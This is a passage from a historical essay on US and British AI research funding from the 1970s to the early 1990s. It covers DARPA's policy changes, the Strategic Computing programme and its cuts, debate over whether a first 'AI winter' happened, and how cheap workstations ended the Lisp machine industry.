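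On 2 April 1975 Licklider sent the researchers he was funding a long email about the new director, which Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* quotes. He wrote that DARPA's leaders increasingly favoured work on the military's immediate problems over basic research. He told the researchers that DARPA had spent more than $50 million on basic AI research in over ten years, and that most people in the Defense Department who were asked what it had done for national defence answered "I don't know" or even "nothing". His office pointed to time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, and to programs such as DENDRAL, but he thought the officials really wanted to know where the intelligent weapons were.

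Licklider added that Heilmeier did not intend to cut the intelligent-systems budget for the time being. But the same amount would have to pay for applications as well as basic research, and Heilmeier wanted other agencies, such as the National Science Foundation, to take over more of the basic work. A laboratory that had been free to study whatever it liked could therefore lose much of its basic research even if DARPA's total spending on AI did not fall. This probably explains much of the bitterness that researchers remembered, and why its cause is so hard to find in the budget.

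### Law or disappointment

The Mansfield Amendment was at most an indirect cause of these demands. Its strict test had lapsed years earlier, and Heilmeier went well beyond the milder rule that replaced it. According to Licklider, DARPA's leaders were reluctant to support research unless someone in the military was ready to take it over as soon as the idea was well formed. Congress had not asked for this, and a different director could have obeyed the law without requiring it.

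Politics still affected DARPA's research. According to Telepolis, the move towards products and relevance began under Lukasik in the early 1970s, and Heilmeier continued it. When Licklider returned to DARPA, he proposed a programme on the science of management information, which failed to win approval in what Telepolis calls "the changed climate with Congress". Heilmeier recalled in the interview with DARPA that he "had to fight for every dollar", because some members of Congress wanted to cut defence spending and preferred to put what remained into weapons systems. He therefore needed results he could describe at a hearing.

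Disappointment was the more direct cause, and the complaints that Licklider reported were about usefulness to the military. Hardly anyone at the Pentagon seems to have argued that AI programs had stopped improving, or that combinatorial explosion would prevent them from improving further. The problem was as much that AI research didn't get credit for its results as that it produced too few. By Licklider's account, time-sharing and new programming techniques had come partly out of AI research, but officials who used them did not think of them as AI.

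The redirection of 1975 was mainly a change of policy, which the slow arrival of applications made easier to defend. Technical limits partly explain why officials were disappointed not to have the intelligent weapons they wanted. A robot that worked reliably outside the laboratory would have found military buyers, and Shakey was nowhere near that. But a sponsor who waits ten years before asking about applications will be disappointed by most basic research, including research that is going well.

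### Haigh's case against a first winter

Thomas Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that the first AI winter never happened. He traces the idea of a winter more to online summaries than to scholarly histories, and he thinks historians have paid too much attention to a few famous laboratories.

Haigh's main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973 and then nearly tripled by mid-1978. Average growth was about 19% a year before the Lighthill report and 23% a year after it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so computing's general popularity cannot explain the increase. By 1978 one ACM member in 11 belonged to SIGART. On Haigh's figures, the proportion in 1969 cannot have been much more than one in 40.

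Other evidence also suggests that the field was growing in the 1970s. The main international AI conference had nearly 1,000 registrants in 1977, and in 1979 researchers founded the American Association for Artificial Intelligence because a special interest group no longer gave them enough independence. Haigh also found that use of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in Google's database of digitised books stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, which people usually remember as a golden age, and then rose steadily through the 1970s.

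The book data are the weakest part of this case. Several well-known books of the period attacked AI, and a critic who writes that artificial intelligence is impossible adds to the count just as an enthusiast does. The membership figures are better evidence because people had to join. But joining a society that circulates news and research abstracts costs little and requires no grant. The SIGART Bulletin divided American AI into a few highly visible sites, many smaller ones, and a scattered group in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. Membership could have risen sharply in the scattered group while the highly visible sites were laying people off.

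Haigh accepts that the leading laboratories may have suffered, but points out that their troubles shaped how the whole field remembered the decade because their researchers and graduates were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. The budget figures support the view that these laboratories suffered modestly. The best-funded ones kept most of their money but lost some of its value to inflation and much of their freedom to choose how to spend it.

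They also had more competitors. The National Research Council reports that enrolment at the main AI centres grew rapidly during DARPA's first decade of support, and many of those students would have later applied for their own grants. If the number of researchers grew even half as fast as SIGART after 1973, a level budget would have meant far less money for each of them. Michael Dertouzos of MIT complained to an interviewer that getting a proposal through now took a year, even for MIT, and that hundreds of contractors were competing for "inky-dinky chunks". Vint Cerf, who worked on DARPA's computer network, recalled that writing proposals and reports about his research left him hardly any time to do it. People who had once got their money with a telephone call could easily have mistaken this growth in the field for a decline.

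Research also continued. Stanford's MYCIN project, which produced a program to help doctors diagnose blood infections, ran from 1972 to 1980, spanning the whole of the supposed winter. Its designers kept the medical rules separate from the part of the program that applied them, so others could reuse that part without the rules. It became the basis of many commercial expert systems in the 1980s.

### What is left to explain

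An AI winter requires a sharp fall in both funding and confidence that lasts for years. In the United States, DARPA's spending on AI dipped and then recovered, although inflation reduced its real value. Some Pentagon officials lost confidence in AI, but confidence rose among the growing number of people who joined the field. Haigh is right that there was no general winter, as long as his claim allows for what happened to robotics at SRI and to general AI research in 1973 and 1974.

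The American record weakens both explanations. Search and hand-built language programs had arguably disappointed their inventors by 1974, but DARPA knew this and kept paying, which counts against the idea that such disappointments cause a winter. The political explanation is weakened too, because the Mansfield Amendment and the demands that followed it changed what researchers had to promise and which projects survived, but did not cut off the field's money.

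Britain is a better example of a funding collapse in the 1970s than the United States, but it was a small part of the field. People who expect AI to go through regular booms and busts often cite the two winters as evidence. The United States, where most of the money was, had only one clear winter, which began in the late 1980s.

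## Strategic Computing: what DARPA cut in the late 1980s and why

DARPA began Strategic Computing in 1983, planning to spend $1 billion over ten years on machine intelligence for the armed forces. By 1989 its computing office had cut spending on AI and robotics by more than a third. The official who made the cuts gave technical reasons for them, which makes them a good test of whether technical limits or a funding shock started the second winter. Roland and Shiman (2002) give the fullest account in *Strategic Computing*. DARPA commissioned their history but stopped paying for it before they had finished, and they got many of their best documents from the attics and garages of former officials.

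### What the programme assumed

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, planned the programme as a pyramid. New chips at the base would go into parallel computers, which divide a task among many processors. Those computers would run AI software for vision, speech, language and expert reasoning, and military systems at the top would use that software.

Kahn wanted to build up the technology and see what uses emerged. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would not pay for anything so vague, even with Japan's Fifth Generation project to worry about. The Good Science Project, in an article on the programme's military customers, describes how Cooper built the proposal around three applications:

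- an autonomous land vehicle for the army, which would plan a route and drive it without a human
- a pilot's associate for the air force, which would watch the aircraft's systems, assess threats and revise the mission plan
- a battle-management system for the navy, which would help commanders track their ships and plan operations

The plan assumed that existing approaches to AI would achieve far more on faster computers. Expert systems of the time had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA promised that Strategic Computing would produce groups of cooperating expert systems with 30,000 rules, applied at 12,000 a second. It estimated that the land vehicle's vision software would need a computer that fit in the vehicle and ran 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, hundreds or thousands of times as many as comparable computers ran in 1983.

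This was a reasonable bet, since faster computers had steadily improved chess programs. But a faster computer could only apply an expert system's rules more quickly, and people still had to write the rules and keep them up to date. DARPA knew this and paid for research on easier ways to collect knowledge. It also wanted a general-purpose expert system that could serve all three applications once loaded with the right knowledge. With the new money, annual spending on AI in Kahn's office was due to rise from $14 million to $44 million. One observer saw a risk that there would be too few scientists to use the money.

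The schedule was also a problem. Cooper needed visible applications quickly, so work on them began at the same time as the research that was supposed to make them possible. The land vehicle's builder had a contract by August 1984, but DARPA didn't start signing up the vision researchers until January 1985 and was still doing so well into 1986.

### The land vehicle

Clinton Kelly, who managed the applications, asked experienced vision researchers how soon the vehicle could reach various goals. He thought their answers were too cautious and "sort of added twenty percent". They objected, and he settled for a schedule they still considered too hard.

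Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won the main contract, worth $10.6 million over three and a half years. It built a boxy white vehicle with eight wheels, ten feet high, with a video camera on top and racks of computers inside. The software searched each picture for the edges of the road, calculated a path down the middle and steered along it. The company tested the vehicle near Denver.

| Date | Task | Result |
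|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Follow a fairly straight paved road for 1 km, driving blind for no more than a quarter of the way | 1,016 m in 1,060 seconds (about 3.5 km/h), with 870 m under visual control |
| November 1985 | Drive at up to 10 km/h, take a sharp bend at 3 km/h, stop at a junction, turn round and return, with no blind driving | Passed |
| Summer 1987 | Cross open country on a route the software chose from a digital map | Drove around gullies, bushes, rocks and steep slopes |
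| November 1987 | Reach 20 km/h on a road, average 10 km/h and avoid obstacles | Reached 20 km/h, averaged 14 km/h and steered around plastic dustbins at up to 8 km/h |

By these measures the project was succeeding. DARPA claimed that even the slow run of May 1985 was 100 times faster than that of any earlier autonomous vehicle. But the vehicle's performance changed from month to month and even test to test. It could tell tarmac from the dirt beside it until heavy vehicles tracked dirt onto the road. In autumn the low sun glittered on pebbles in the road and confused the software. Shadows and fresh patches of asphalt also caused errors.

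The University of Maryland wrote a series of road-following programs, each to fix a fault in the one before. The first worked in the laboratory, but on the road it sometimes calculated that the road folded back under itself. The second assumed that the ground was flat, so it failed on hills. The third handled hills but not bends. The fourth handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. Hardware held back the fourth program, as DARPA had expected. The first three failed because they got the shape of the road wrong, which a faster computer would not have fixed.

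The demonstrations also discouraged Martin Marietta from looking for general solutions. A public failure would have embarrassed DARPA, so the engineers chose safe, narrow methods that would pass the next test. One contractor's program for avoiding obstacles worked on roads but not in a car park. The day after the November 1987 demonstration, a panel met to review the project, and Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon criticised it as "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and, in April 1988, cancelled the project, which had cost more than $13 million. The army had never shown much interest, and one officer complained that the vehicle would be an easy target because it was big, slow and white.

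Carnegie Mellon continued with a converted van called Navlab, which drove at ten centimetres a second in early tests. A successor it built in the 1990s reached 62 miles an hour on the highway using neural networks, which Strategic Computing had neglected. As with speech recognition at IBM, research that was still funded continued to progress, but with a different method.

### The pilot's associate and the naval systems

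DARPA gave $13.2 million to a team led by Lockheed and $8.8 million to one led by McDonnell Aircraft to develop the pilot's associate. Both companies added their own money, hoping for an advantage in the competition to build the air force's next fighter. In March 1988 Lockheed's system flew a simulated mission in which it dealt with a stuck fuel valve, made a new plan and advised the pilot on evasive action. The computing for the 30-minute flight took 180 minutes. The Good Science Project reports that nobody considered this behind schedule, because the planners expected suitable parallel computers by about 1990.

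DARPA then told the air force to stop experimenting and produce a working system on existing computers, because a presidential commission had recommended that the agency build more prototypes for the armed forces. (The Good Science Project presents the change as the air force's own choice, but Roland and Shiman quote Carl Lizza, an air force scientist on the project, who was shocked by the order.) Lockheed switched to a more conservative design. Officials called the final demonstration of June 1992 an "unqualified success", but Lizza thought the cockpit displays were "anything but intelligent or intuitive". No such system was in operational use by the end of the 1990s.

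The navy got more for its money. At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor, an expert system called FRESH monitored which ships were ready for duty and helped to assign them. By 1987 the navy used it routinely, and it did in 90 minutes what took the staff about 15 hours. A related system on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* was useful but could not keep up with events as they happened. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon had no security clearances, so the navy removed the classified data before sending the software back to them for improvement.

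FRESH's job suited an expert system because the facts about each ship arrived as text and numbers, the staff could explain how they made assignments, and an answer was still useful an hour later. By contrast, the land vehicle had to interpret raw images as it moved, and the pilot's associate had to respond within seconds.

### Faster computers without a general expert system

DARPA hired two young Californian companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build a general-purpose expert system. Teknowledge's product, ABE, was supposed to let programs of different kinds work together, but it was late and did not do everything the company had promised. IntelliCorp's researchers improved separate parts of their system, but the parts never worked together. Both companies went back to building systems for one customer at a time.

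Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led Teknowledge's work, gradually lowered his expectations in print. In 1987 he described the goal as 10,000 rules or more, a third of the original figure. In 1992 he made no predictions about speed and wrote that the field still had no theory of how to enlarge a set of rules while keeping its behaviour intelligible. A year later he concluded that the current technology had "no hope" of producing robust and general human-like intelligence, though he insisted that expert systems had a secure place in industry. Because he had every reason to defend the approach, his doubts are strong evidence of its limits.

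Strategic Computing beat its hardware target by about four years. The goal was a machine that could do a billion arithmetic operations a second by 1992. By 1988 the second model of the Connection Machine, which had 65,536 simple processors, sustained between two and ten billion on large problems, though it was hard to program for most purposes. The faster hardware had not brought the general expert system any closer.

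*ARPA and SCI*, an online essay about Roland and Shiman's book, takes this as proof that the programme came too early. It argues that AI in the 1980s had too little computing power and no methods that could have used more. Roland and Shiman place more weight on management. Directors came and went, DARPA tried at least eight ways of organising the programme, and the parts failed to connect. The essay replies that the programme would have failed anyway, so the bureaucratic troubles amounted to "shooting a dead horse". This seems right for expert systems, since Teknowledge and IntelliCorp each failed at a task within their control. It is less convincing for the land vehicle, whose builder had to use whatever was available while the relevant research was only starting.

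### The budget cuts of 1986

Strategic Computing's first big cuts came from an effort to reduce the federal deficit, not from AI's performance. In December 1985 President Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which required automatic spending cuts. He exempted military personnel and his missile-defence programme, so the rest of the Defense Department took larger cuts. Between January and July 1986 the combined budget of DARPA's two main computing offices fell by 31%, from $244.5 million to $169.4 million.

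DARPA's leaders made the shortage worse by moving money to projects they preferred. James Tegnalia, acting director in late 1985 and then deputy to Robert Duncan, favoured tank armour and the weapons to defeat it. Duncan favoured a proposed aircraft that might fly into orbit, which took $100 million in 1987. Saul Amarel, the AI researcher who now ran the computing office, spent much of his two years there defending its budget.

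These cuts were clearly a funding shock, but the largest were not to AI. Within Strategic Computing, the budget for parallel computers dropped from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million during 1986. The AI budget fell from $21.5 million to $19.8 million, then rose to $22.9 million in 1987.

AI researchers still suffered indirectly, because they had been counting on the computers. The land-vehicle and battle-management projects did not get all the parallel machines they expected, and DARPA bought far fewer prototypes for people to write software on. Some insiders blamed the cuts for the programme's failure to achieve more. They have a point, since DARPA never fully carried out its plan to give AI researchers much faster computers and see what they could do. But better funding might not have saved the general expert system, whose builders had trouble making its parts work together regardless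 of how fast the computers were.

### Schwartz's reasons

Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, replaced Amarel in the autumn of 1987. The market for Lisp machines, which Strategic Computing had helped support, was already collapsing. Schwartz believed that AI was possible in principle but that current research was nowhere near achieving it.

In "The Limits of Artificial Intelligence", an article in a 1987 encyclopedia of AI, he had argued that a general technology of intelligence would need unifying principles that let a program organise knowledge for itself in any subject. Nobody had found such principles. Expert systems succeeded because their builders had narrowed the task and then programmed it cleverly, so success in one subject did little to help with the next. He thought researchers might have to build many separate systems, each for one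 kind of reasoning. If he was right, the general technology that DARPA was paying Teknowledge and IntelliCorp to build was not yet possible.

At DARPA he added that computers were still too slow for AI's algorithms, and that the algorithms could not cope as problems grew to realistic size. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon, which no number of oarsmen could do, and argued that more money would not help without new ideas.

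Schwartz also thought DARPA should behave like a surfer waiting for a wave, not a swimmer struggling against the current towards a fixed point. An IBM official had told him that the company needed to spend $1 billion a year just to keep up with Japanese mainframe computers, and DARPA's budget was tiny by comparison. In the late 1980s he saw parallel computers as the wave.

Although Amarel was an AI researcher who believed in the programme, he had already reached a similar conclusion about general-purpose systems. By 1986 he was steering work towards systems for particular tasks, on the grounds that there was "no single universal mechanism for problem solving". He responded by changing the research and raising the budget for expert systems, whereas Schwartz cut that budget. The technical diagnosis alone therefore did not dictate the cut.

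### What he cut and what he kept

| Budget | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI and robotics in the computing office | $47 million (1987) | Under $31 million (1989) |
| Expert systems | $3.6 million (1986), $5.2 million (1988) | $3 million (1990) |
| Strategic Computing as a whole | $102.3 million (1987), $132 million (1988) | Under $100 million (1990) |

Schwartz cut some AI programmes and expanded others. He raised spending on Navlab and on speech recognition, where researchers were developing standard tests to measure their progress. He also started small programmes in machine learning and in models based on the brain. He ended funding for the land vehicle and let other applications pass to the armed forces or lapse.

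He moved what money he could to parallel computing, but it was not enough for Stephen Squires, who ran that work and hoped to reach a trillion operations a second. In 1989 the budget for developing parallel machines was still about $20 million. Larger sums came after 1990, when the White House and Congress made high-performance computing a national programme. Its "grand challenges" were mostly numerical problems such as weather prediction. DARPA drafted but never released a plan for a second phase of Strategic Computing, in which machine intelligence was no longer a separate area but part of "software". The agency also stopped publishing annual reports on Strategic Computing after 1988, so Congress never got a formal account of what had happened to the machine intelligence research it had funded.

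### Federal spending on AI, to 1988 and after

Government-wide budgets for AI research seem to contradict this picture. The table compares the National Research Council's figures for federal AI research with Roland and Shiman's figures for Strategic Computing, in millions of dollars.

| Year | AI without Strategic Computing | AI with Strategic Computing | Difference | Strategic Computing's own budget |
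|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 56.6 | 105.6 | 49.0 | – |
| 1985 | 94.1 | 157.1 | 63.0 | 68.2 |
| 1986 | 136 | 252 | 116 | 116 |
| 1987 | 165 | 257 | 92 | 102.3 |
| 1988 | 159 | 274 | 115 | 132 |

The total was still rising in 1988, by about 7%. But the amount that Strategic Computing adds to it is close to the programme's entire budget each year, and in 1986 the two are identical. The total therefore almost certainly includes chips and parallel computers as well as AI. In 1987, for example, Strategic Computing added $92 million to the federal figure, while its AI research budget was $22.9 million. (The applications used AI too, but they cannot account for all of the difference.)

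Excluding Strategic Computing, federal AI funding fell slightly in 1988. DARPA cut its basic AI research from $44 million to $36 million that year, while agencies outside the Defense Department raised theirs from $26.5 million to $35 million, offsetting the cut. So a researcher who depended on DARPA could have been short of money while a colleague with a civilian grant was doing well.

The National Research Council's series stops in 1988, but Schwartz's cuts show up mainly in 1989 and 1990. He arrived at about the start of fiscal 1988, when most of that year's budget was probably settled. Later figures cover only parts of the field. DARPA restored much of its basic AI funding for 1991, and in 1995 it spent roughly $60 million on an applied programme called Intelligent Systems and Software, which also paid for manufacturing automation. These figures can't be reliably joined to the earlier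 series, but they show that DARPA was still spending tens of millions of dollars a year on AI and related software in the middle of the supposed winter.

### The case against Schwartz

Many AI researchers thought Schwartz had made up his mind before he saw their work. Richard Fikes, who led IntelliCorp's project, remembered contractors standing alone at the far end of a hotel dining hall, with 15 minutes or less to justify their funding. He called it "Kafkaesque" and said Schwartz had clearly come to kill the programmes. At Carnegie Mellon, researchers presented measurements of three years' progress in speech, language and autonomous driving. Schwartz told them he saw no improvement, because he "didn't see any new ideas". One of the researchers concluded that they would have got an "F" whatever they had done.

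Schwartz had published his verdict on expert systems before he had the power to act on it. He had also worked on a parallel computer, so the money was moving towards his own speciality. But Edward Feigenbaum, the leading promoter of expert systems, felt that Schwartz had treated him fairly. Schwartz also gave more money to two of the three lines of work that Carnegie Mellon had shown him, which suggests that he was not hostile to AI.

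The Carnegie Mellon meeting exposes a weakness in Schwartz's reasoning. The researchers had evidence that their methods were still improving, but Schwartz predicted that the improvement would stop. That was a good prediction for general-purpose expert systems and for vision based on hand-written rules, but it would have been wrong for speech and language, since both programmes met or exceeded the 1983 goals.

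Schwartz's critics' best example of work that paid off is DART, a program that grew out of Strategic Computing and helped plan the movement of troops and supplies for the Gulf War of 1990–91. Roland and Shiman report the claim that DART justified everything the programme had spent on AI. Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time, went further. *ARPA and SCI* quotes him as saying that within months DART had repaid 30 years of the agency's AI investment. Reis was hardly a neutral judge, and the essay suggests that his remark may reflect the cost of wars and the state of military logistics as much as the value of AI. Still, the military clearly found DART valuable. It was a specialised planning system, the kind that Schwartz thought could succeed, so it does not refute his diagnosis, but it does suggest that he undervalued what such systems could do for the armed forces.

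Robert Simpson, who managed AI projects at DARPA, argued against the cuts at the time. He compiled a list of more than 80 AI systems in use or at the prototype stage and said that the price of one bomber would fund the field for a decade. He failed to persuade Schwartz but did persuade Craig Fields, who had recruited Schwartz and pressed him to cut even more. Fields then restored much of the basic AI budget for 1991. The methods had not changed much in three years, so at least part of the cut must have depended on who was judging them.

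John Alic, writing in Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* (2003), thought it misleading to call Strategic Computing a failure, partly because military systems can take 15 or 20 years to reach the field. He could find few civilian products by 2003. Autonomous driving took longer, and *ARPA and SCI* traces a line from the programme's vehicles to DARPA's later races for driverless cars and then to Waymo's taxis. DARPA was funding autonomous ground vehicles again by 1992, this time with the army sharing the cost.

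## Lisp machines: how cheap workstations destroyed an AI industry

Symbolics, the largest maker of Lisp machines, began losing money in the summer of 1986, more than a year before Jacob Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office and cut its spending on AI. Its customers were starting to find that they could run Lisp for much less money on general-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems and others. Symbolics also suffered because many of its customers depended on DARPA, some had expected too much of expert systems, and the company's managers were fighting each other.

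### Why Lisp ran badly on 1970s computers

Researchers at MIT's AI Laboratory ran Lisp on a large shared computer. Dan Weinreb, a Symbolics founder who had worked at the laboratory, recalls in *Rebuttal to Stallman’s Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI* that 15 people used a machine with a one-megahertz processor and two megabytes of memory.

The PDP-10, the standard machine for this work, could not give a Lisp program enough memory. Lisp builds lists out of pairs of pointers, which are numbers that identify places in memory. One pointer leads to an item and the other to the rest of the list. The PDP-10 stored each pair in a 36-bit word, leaving 18 bits for each pointer. Eighteen bits can identify only 2¹⁸, or 262,144, words, so a program could use at most about 1.2 megabytes, while a large expert system could need several. *Symbolics, Inc*, an MIT case study of the company by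 Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, gives the limit as 256 kilobytes, but each place in memory held a 36-bit word, not a byte.

Lisp also made the processor do extra work. In a language such as Fortran, the programmer declares in advance that a variable will hold, say, a whole number, and the computer can add two such variables with one instruction. A Lisp variable may hold a number and later a list, so the program has to check what each variable holds before adding them. On an ordinary computer, each check took additional instructions.

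Lisp programs constantly create lists and abandon them. A garbage collector finds the abandoned memory and makes it available again. The PDP-10 had no instructions to help with this, and most garbage collectors of the time caused noticeable pauses.

### What the special hardware did

Tom Knight and Richard Greenblatt began designing a computer for Lisp at MIT in 1974. Each user would have their own processor, and its instructions would match the operations that Lisp programs perform most often. In his 1979 thesis, Knight reported that the code for a short factorial function took 576 bits on the PDP-10 and 160 on his machine.

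The most important addition was the tag. In the original design, 4 of the 32 bits in every word recorded what kind of data the other 28 contained. Symbolics later moved to 36-bit words. *Analysis of a Benchmark Suite to Evaluate Mixed Numeric and Symbolic Processing* (Ragharan and Galant, 1992), a NASA study of several computers, explains that the Symbolics 3675 checked types while carrying out an instruction. Programmers therefore got the safety of the check with almost no loss of speed. The machine also stored the items of a list side by side where it could, which made many pointers unnecessary and saved up to half the memory.

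Symbolics added instructions that only the garbage collector used. Russell Noftsker, the company's chief executive for most of this period, told Graylin and colleagues that programs ran faster with the collector on than off. He also said that programmers were ten times as productive on a Symbolics machine as on the alternatives. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but many former users remember the programming tools fondly.

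### How ordinary computers caught up

By the mid-1980s, Sun and its competitors were building workstations around 32-bit microprocessors, which removed the PDP-10's limit on memory. Better software solved many of the other problems of running Lisp on ordinary hardware. Ragharan and Galant describe a Lisp system that divides memory into segments and keeps a single type of data in each, so a pointer's address identifies the type of data it points to without a hardware tag. Programmers could also declare types in the parts of a program where speed mattered, and the compiler would leave out the checks. Sun's later SPARC processor also had some instructions for tagged data.

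Symbolics had helped create this competition. According to *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, Symbolics laid off a group of programmers in 1983 who were working on Lisp for ordinary computers. They helped found Lucid, which supplied Lisp to Sun, Hewlett-Packard, IBM and other computer makers. Weinreb thought the new systems were "not quite as good as ours, but good enough for most purposes".

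The workstation companies also had an advantage of scale. Sun could buy processors from Motorola, which sold them to many other customers, while Symbolics had to design its own. Suppose a new processor costs $20 million to design. A company that sells 2,000 computers must recover $10,000 from each, but a chip maker that sells a million processors needs only $20 from each. Knight estimates that Symbolics built only 1,000 to 2,000 machines in its main product line, the 3600 series.

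The large chip makers could therefore afford to improve their processors quickly. Phillips cites Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every 18 months, and notes that people commonly expect speed to double with it. At that rate, ordinary processors become about 2.5 times as fast in two years, and Symbolics was two years late with the successor to the 3600 series. A fourfold advantage from special hardware would disappear in three years if its maker did not improve the hardware.

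### Price and speed in 1987

GigaMos Systems' *Gabriel Benchmarks*, a confidential table from December 1987, gives times for a standard set of Lisp programs. GigaMos had bought the remains of Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), a competitor of Symbolics, and was designing its own Lisp processor. The table below shows five of the results, in seconds. The faster version of the Symbolics 3600 had an extra unit for fetching instructions.

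| Program | Symbolics 3600 | Faster 3600 | Sun 3/260 | Sun 4/260 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyer (proves a theorem) | 11.99 | 9.40 | 6.58 | 3.40 |
| Browse (searches a database) | 30.80 | 21.43 | 22.1 | 5.09 |
| Traverse (builds and explores a network) | 49.95 | 35.34 | 25.24 | 6.51 |
| Triangle (solves a board puzzle) | 151.70 | 116.99 | 71.83 | 28.14 |
| FFT (numerical calculation) | 4.75 | 3.87 | 69.46 | – |

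The Sun 3/260 roughly matched or beat the Symbolics machines on every program except the numerical one, where it was about 18 times slower than the faster 3600. The newer Sun 4/260 was about three to five times as fast as the better Symbolics machine on the four programs timed on both.

Graylin and colleagues report that a Symbolics 3600-series machine cost between $36,000 and $125,000 in 1988, while Suns started at $14,000. The Suns in the table were faster than the cheapest model and would have cost more. But if the $14,000 Sun was only half as fast as the 3/260, it would have run the Boyer program in 13.2 seconds, against 12 seconds for the slower 3600. Multiplying price by time gives about 185,000 dollar-seconds for the Sun and 432,000 for a $36,000 Symbolics, so the Sun would still have done about 2.3 times as much work for the money.

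This comparison favors the Suns, because GigaMos used timings in which the programmers had declared all the types. Without the declarations, GigaMos expected the Suns to take several times as long as the Explorer II, a Lisp machine from Texas Instruments. The Explorer II ran Boyer in 6.03 seconds. If the Sun 3/260 took three times as long, it would need 18 seconds, nearly twice as long as the faster 3600. The Sun would then have to cost no more than about $26,000 to match a $50,000 Symbolics machine for value. Compiler settings mattered so much that Stanford researchers ran one of their test programs under four of them, each balancing speed and safety differently, according to Shortliffe's *Lisp Performance Studies*.

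This may explain why a trade newspaper reported in May 1988 that the best Lisp machines outperformed workstations. The article, which Horton (1988) reprinted in *Re*, an online post, also said that workstations were far cheaper. The special hardware still had some benefit for someone exploring new ideas in Lisp without declaring types, but it was hard to justify for someone running a finished program.

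The bigger potential market was for machines to run finished programs. If Noftsker was right about productivity, a $100,000 machine was a bargain for a company with well-paid programmers. But every user of the finished program would also need a computer. For 50 users, the cheapest Symbolics machines would have cost $1.8 million and the cheapest Suns $700,000. The Suns could also run a growing range of other software. Weinreb says Symbolics always intended to sell machines through other software companies. According to him, only one, the design-software firm ICAD, ever made a product that ran exclusively on Symbolics machines.

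### Symbolics' accounts

Graylin and colleagues give the company's revenue, in millions of dollars, for three fiscal years, each starting around July of the previous year.

| Fiscal year | Products | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 101.6 | 12.6 | 114.2 |
| 1987 | 82.1 | 21.6 | 103.7 |
| 1988 | 55.6 | 25.5 | 81.1 |

Product revenue fell by 45% in two years. Revenue from services such as training and consulting doubled, but the increase replaced less than a third of the lost sales. According to the article that Horton reprinted, the company lost more than $25 million in fiscal 1987, then $4.5 million and $2.7 million in the next two quarters. Tech Monitor reported that only $2.2 million of the $4.5 million loss came from operations.

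Falling prices may account for much of the early decline in Symbolics's product revenue. According to Phillips, the price of a Symbolics machine dropped from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, an average of about 19% a year. At that rate, selling the same number of machines in fiscal 1987 as in 1986 would have reduced product revenue by 19%, almost exactly the actual decline. The 32% fall the next year suggests that Symbolics was then selling fewer machines as well. This calculation is rough because the mix of models changed, but it is consistent with Symbolics first cutting prices to keep its customers and then losing them.

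Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in January 1993. Its software lasted longer than its processors, and by 1999 an ordinary DEC Alpha computer could emulate a Symbolics machine at about the speed of the original chips.

### Why the whole market collapsed

The strongest evidence that workstations were the main cause is that every large maker of Lisp machines failed or gave up. In 1986 Symbolics had 58% of a $200 million market, LMI 13%, Texas Instruments 12% and Xerox 9%. LMI filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. Xerox moved its AI business into a separate company in 1988 and shut it down the next year. Texas Instruments, a far larger firm that could afford to lose money on its machines, discontinued them in 1991. These companies had different managers and funding, but they all sold special-purpose computers that competed with Sun's.

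Companies selling Lisp for ordinary computers also struggled, although they should have prospered if customers had simply been replacing expensive Lisp machines with cheap workstations. Lucid's annual revenue never exceeded $5 million, and the computer makers lost interest when the Lisp market failed to grow. Gold Hill, which sold Lisp for personal computers, shrank from 85 employees to about ten by March 1990. Corporate computing departments wanted programs that worked with their existing databases, and few of their staff knew Lisp. Cheap workstations explain why Lisp machines lost their customers, but Lisp itself was also losing ground to languages such as C.

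DARPA's role is harder to measure. Graylin and colleagues argue that researchers working on President Reagan's missile-defence programme bought many of the machines, and that sales fell when the programme ended. Weinreb doubts that missile-defence money mattered so much, but accepts the argument if it is applied to DARPA's money instead. Weinreb is more convincing, since missile defence escaped the automatic cuts of 1986 and continued into the 1990s. DARPA's computing budgets did shrink in the first half of 1986, just before Symbolics' first loss. But federal spending on AI as a whole was still rising, and nobody gives a figure for how many machines DARPA's money bought. The cuts probably made a bad year worse, but they cannot explain why customers who still had money chose Suns.

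Disappointment with expert systems came too late to have started the decline, if Weinreb is right to date the backlash to about 1988. But it helps explain why sales never recovered, since the promise of expert systems had persuaded many customers to buy the machines. Some of those customers had done well. American Express used a Symbolics machine to help staff decide whether to approve purchases, and the savings gave it an annual return of 45–67% on its investment. But Phillips also describes companies that bought Lisp machines because of the publicity and did not know what to do with them.

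Bad management hurt Symbolics. Graylin and colleagues consider it the fundamental cause of the company's decline, and almost every staff member they interviewed named a different company goal. The engineers designed their own monitors, printers and network software. In 1987 the company spent twice the industry average on research and development, and it had taken ten-year leases on offices it turned out not to need. The board cancelled a project to run Lisp programs on Intel's processors, though the project might have given the company a cheaper product. Noftsker wanted to keep designing new machines, while Brian Sear, the president, wanted to concentrate on existing products and sell the software separately. The board removed both of them in early 1988.

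Better managers might have turned Symbolics into a software company in time, but they could hardly have saved the Lisp machine. Knight, also a founder, thought the company would probably have struggled even with good management. Weinreb's explanation is that Symbolics responded slowly because employees believed so strongly in special hardware that anyone who questioned it seemed not to understand the company.

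### What happened to the software

If the Lisp machine business had collapsed because AI itself was failing, the makers of expert-system software should have failed too. Many of them had written their products in Lisp, so they had to move them to other computers. The table shows what happened to six companies, according to Phillips.

| Company | Use of ordinary computers | What followed |
|---|---|---|
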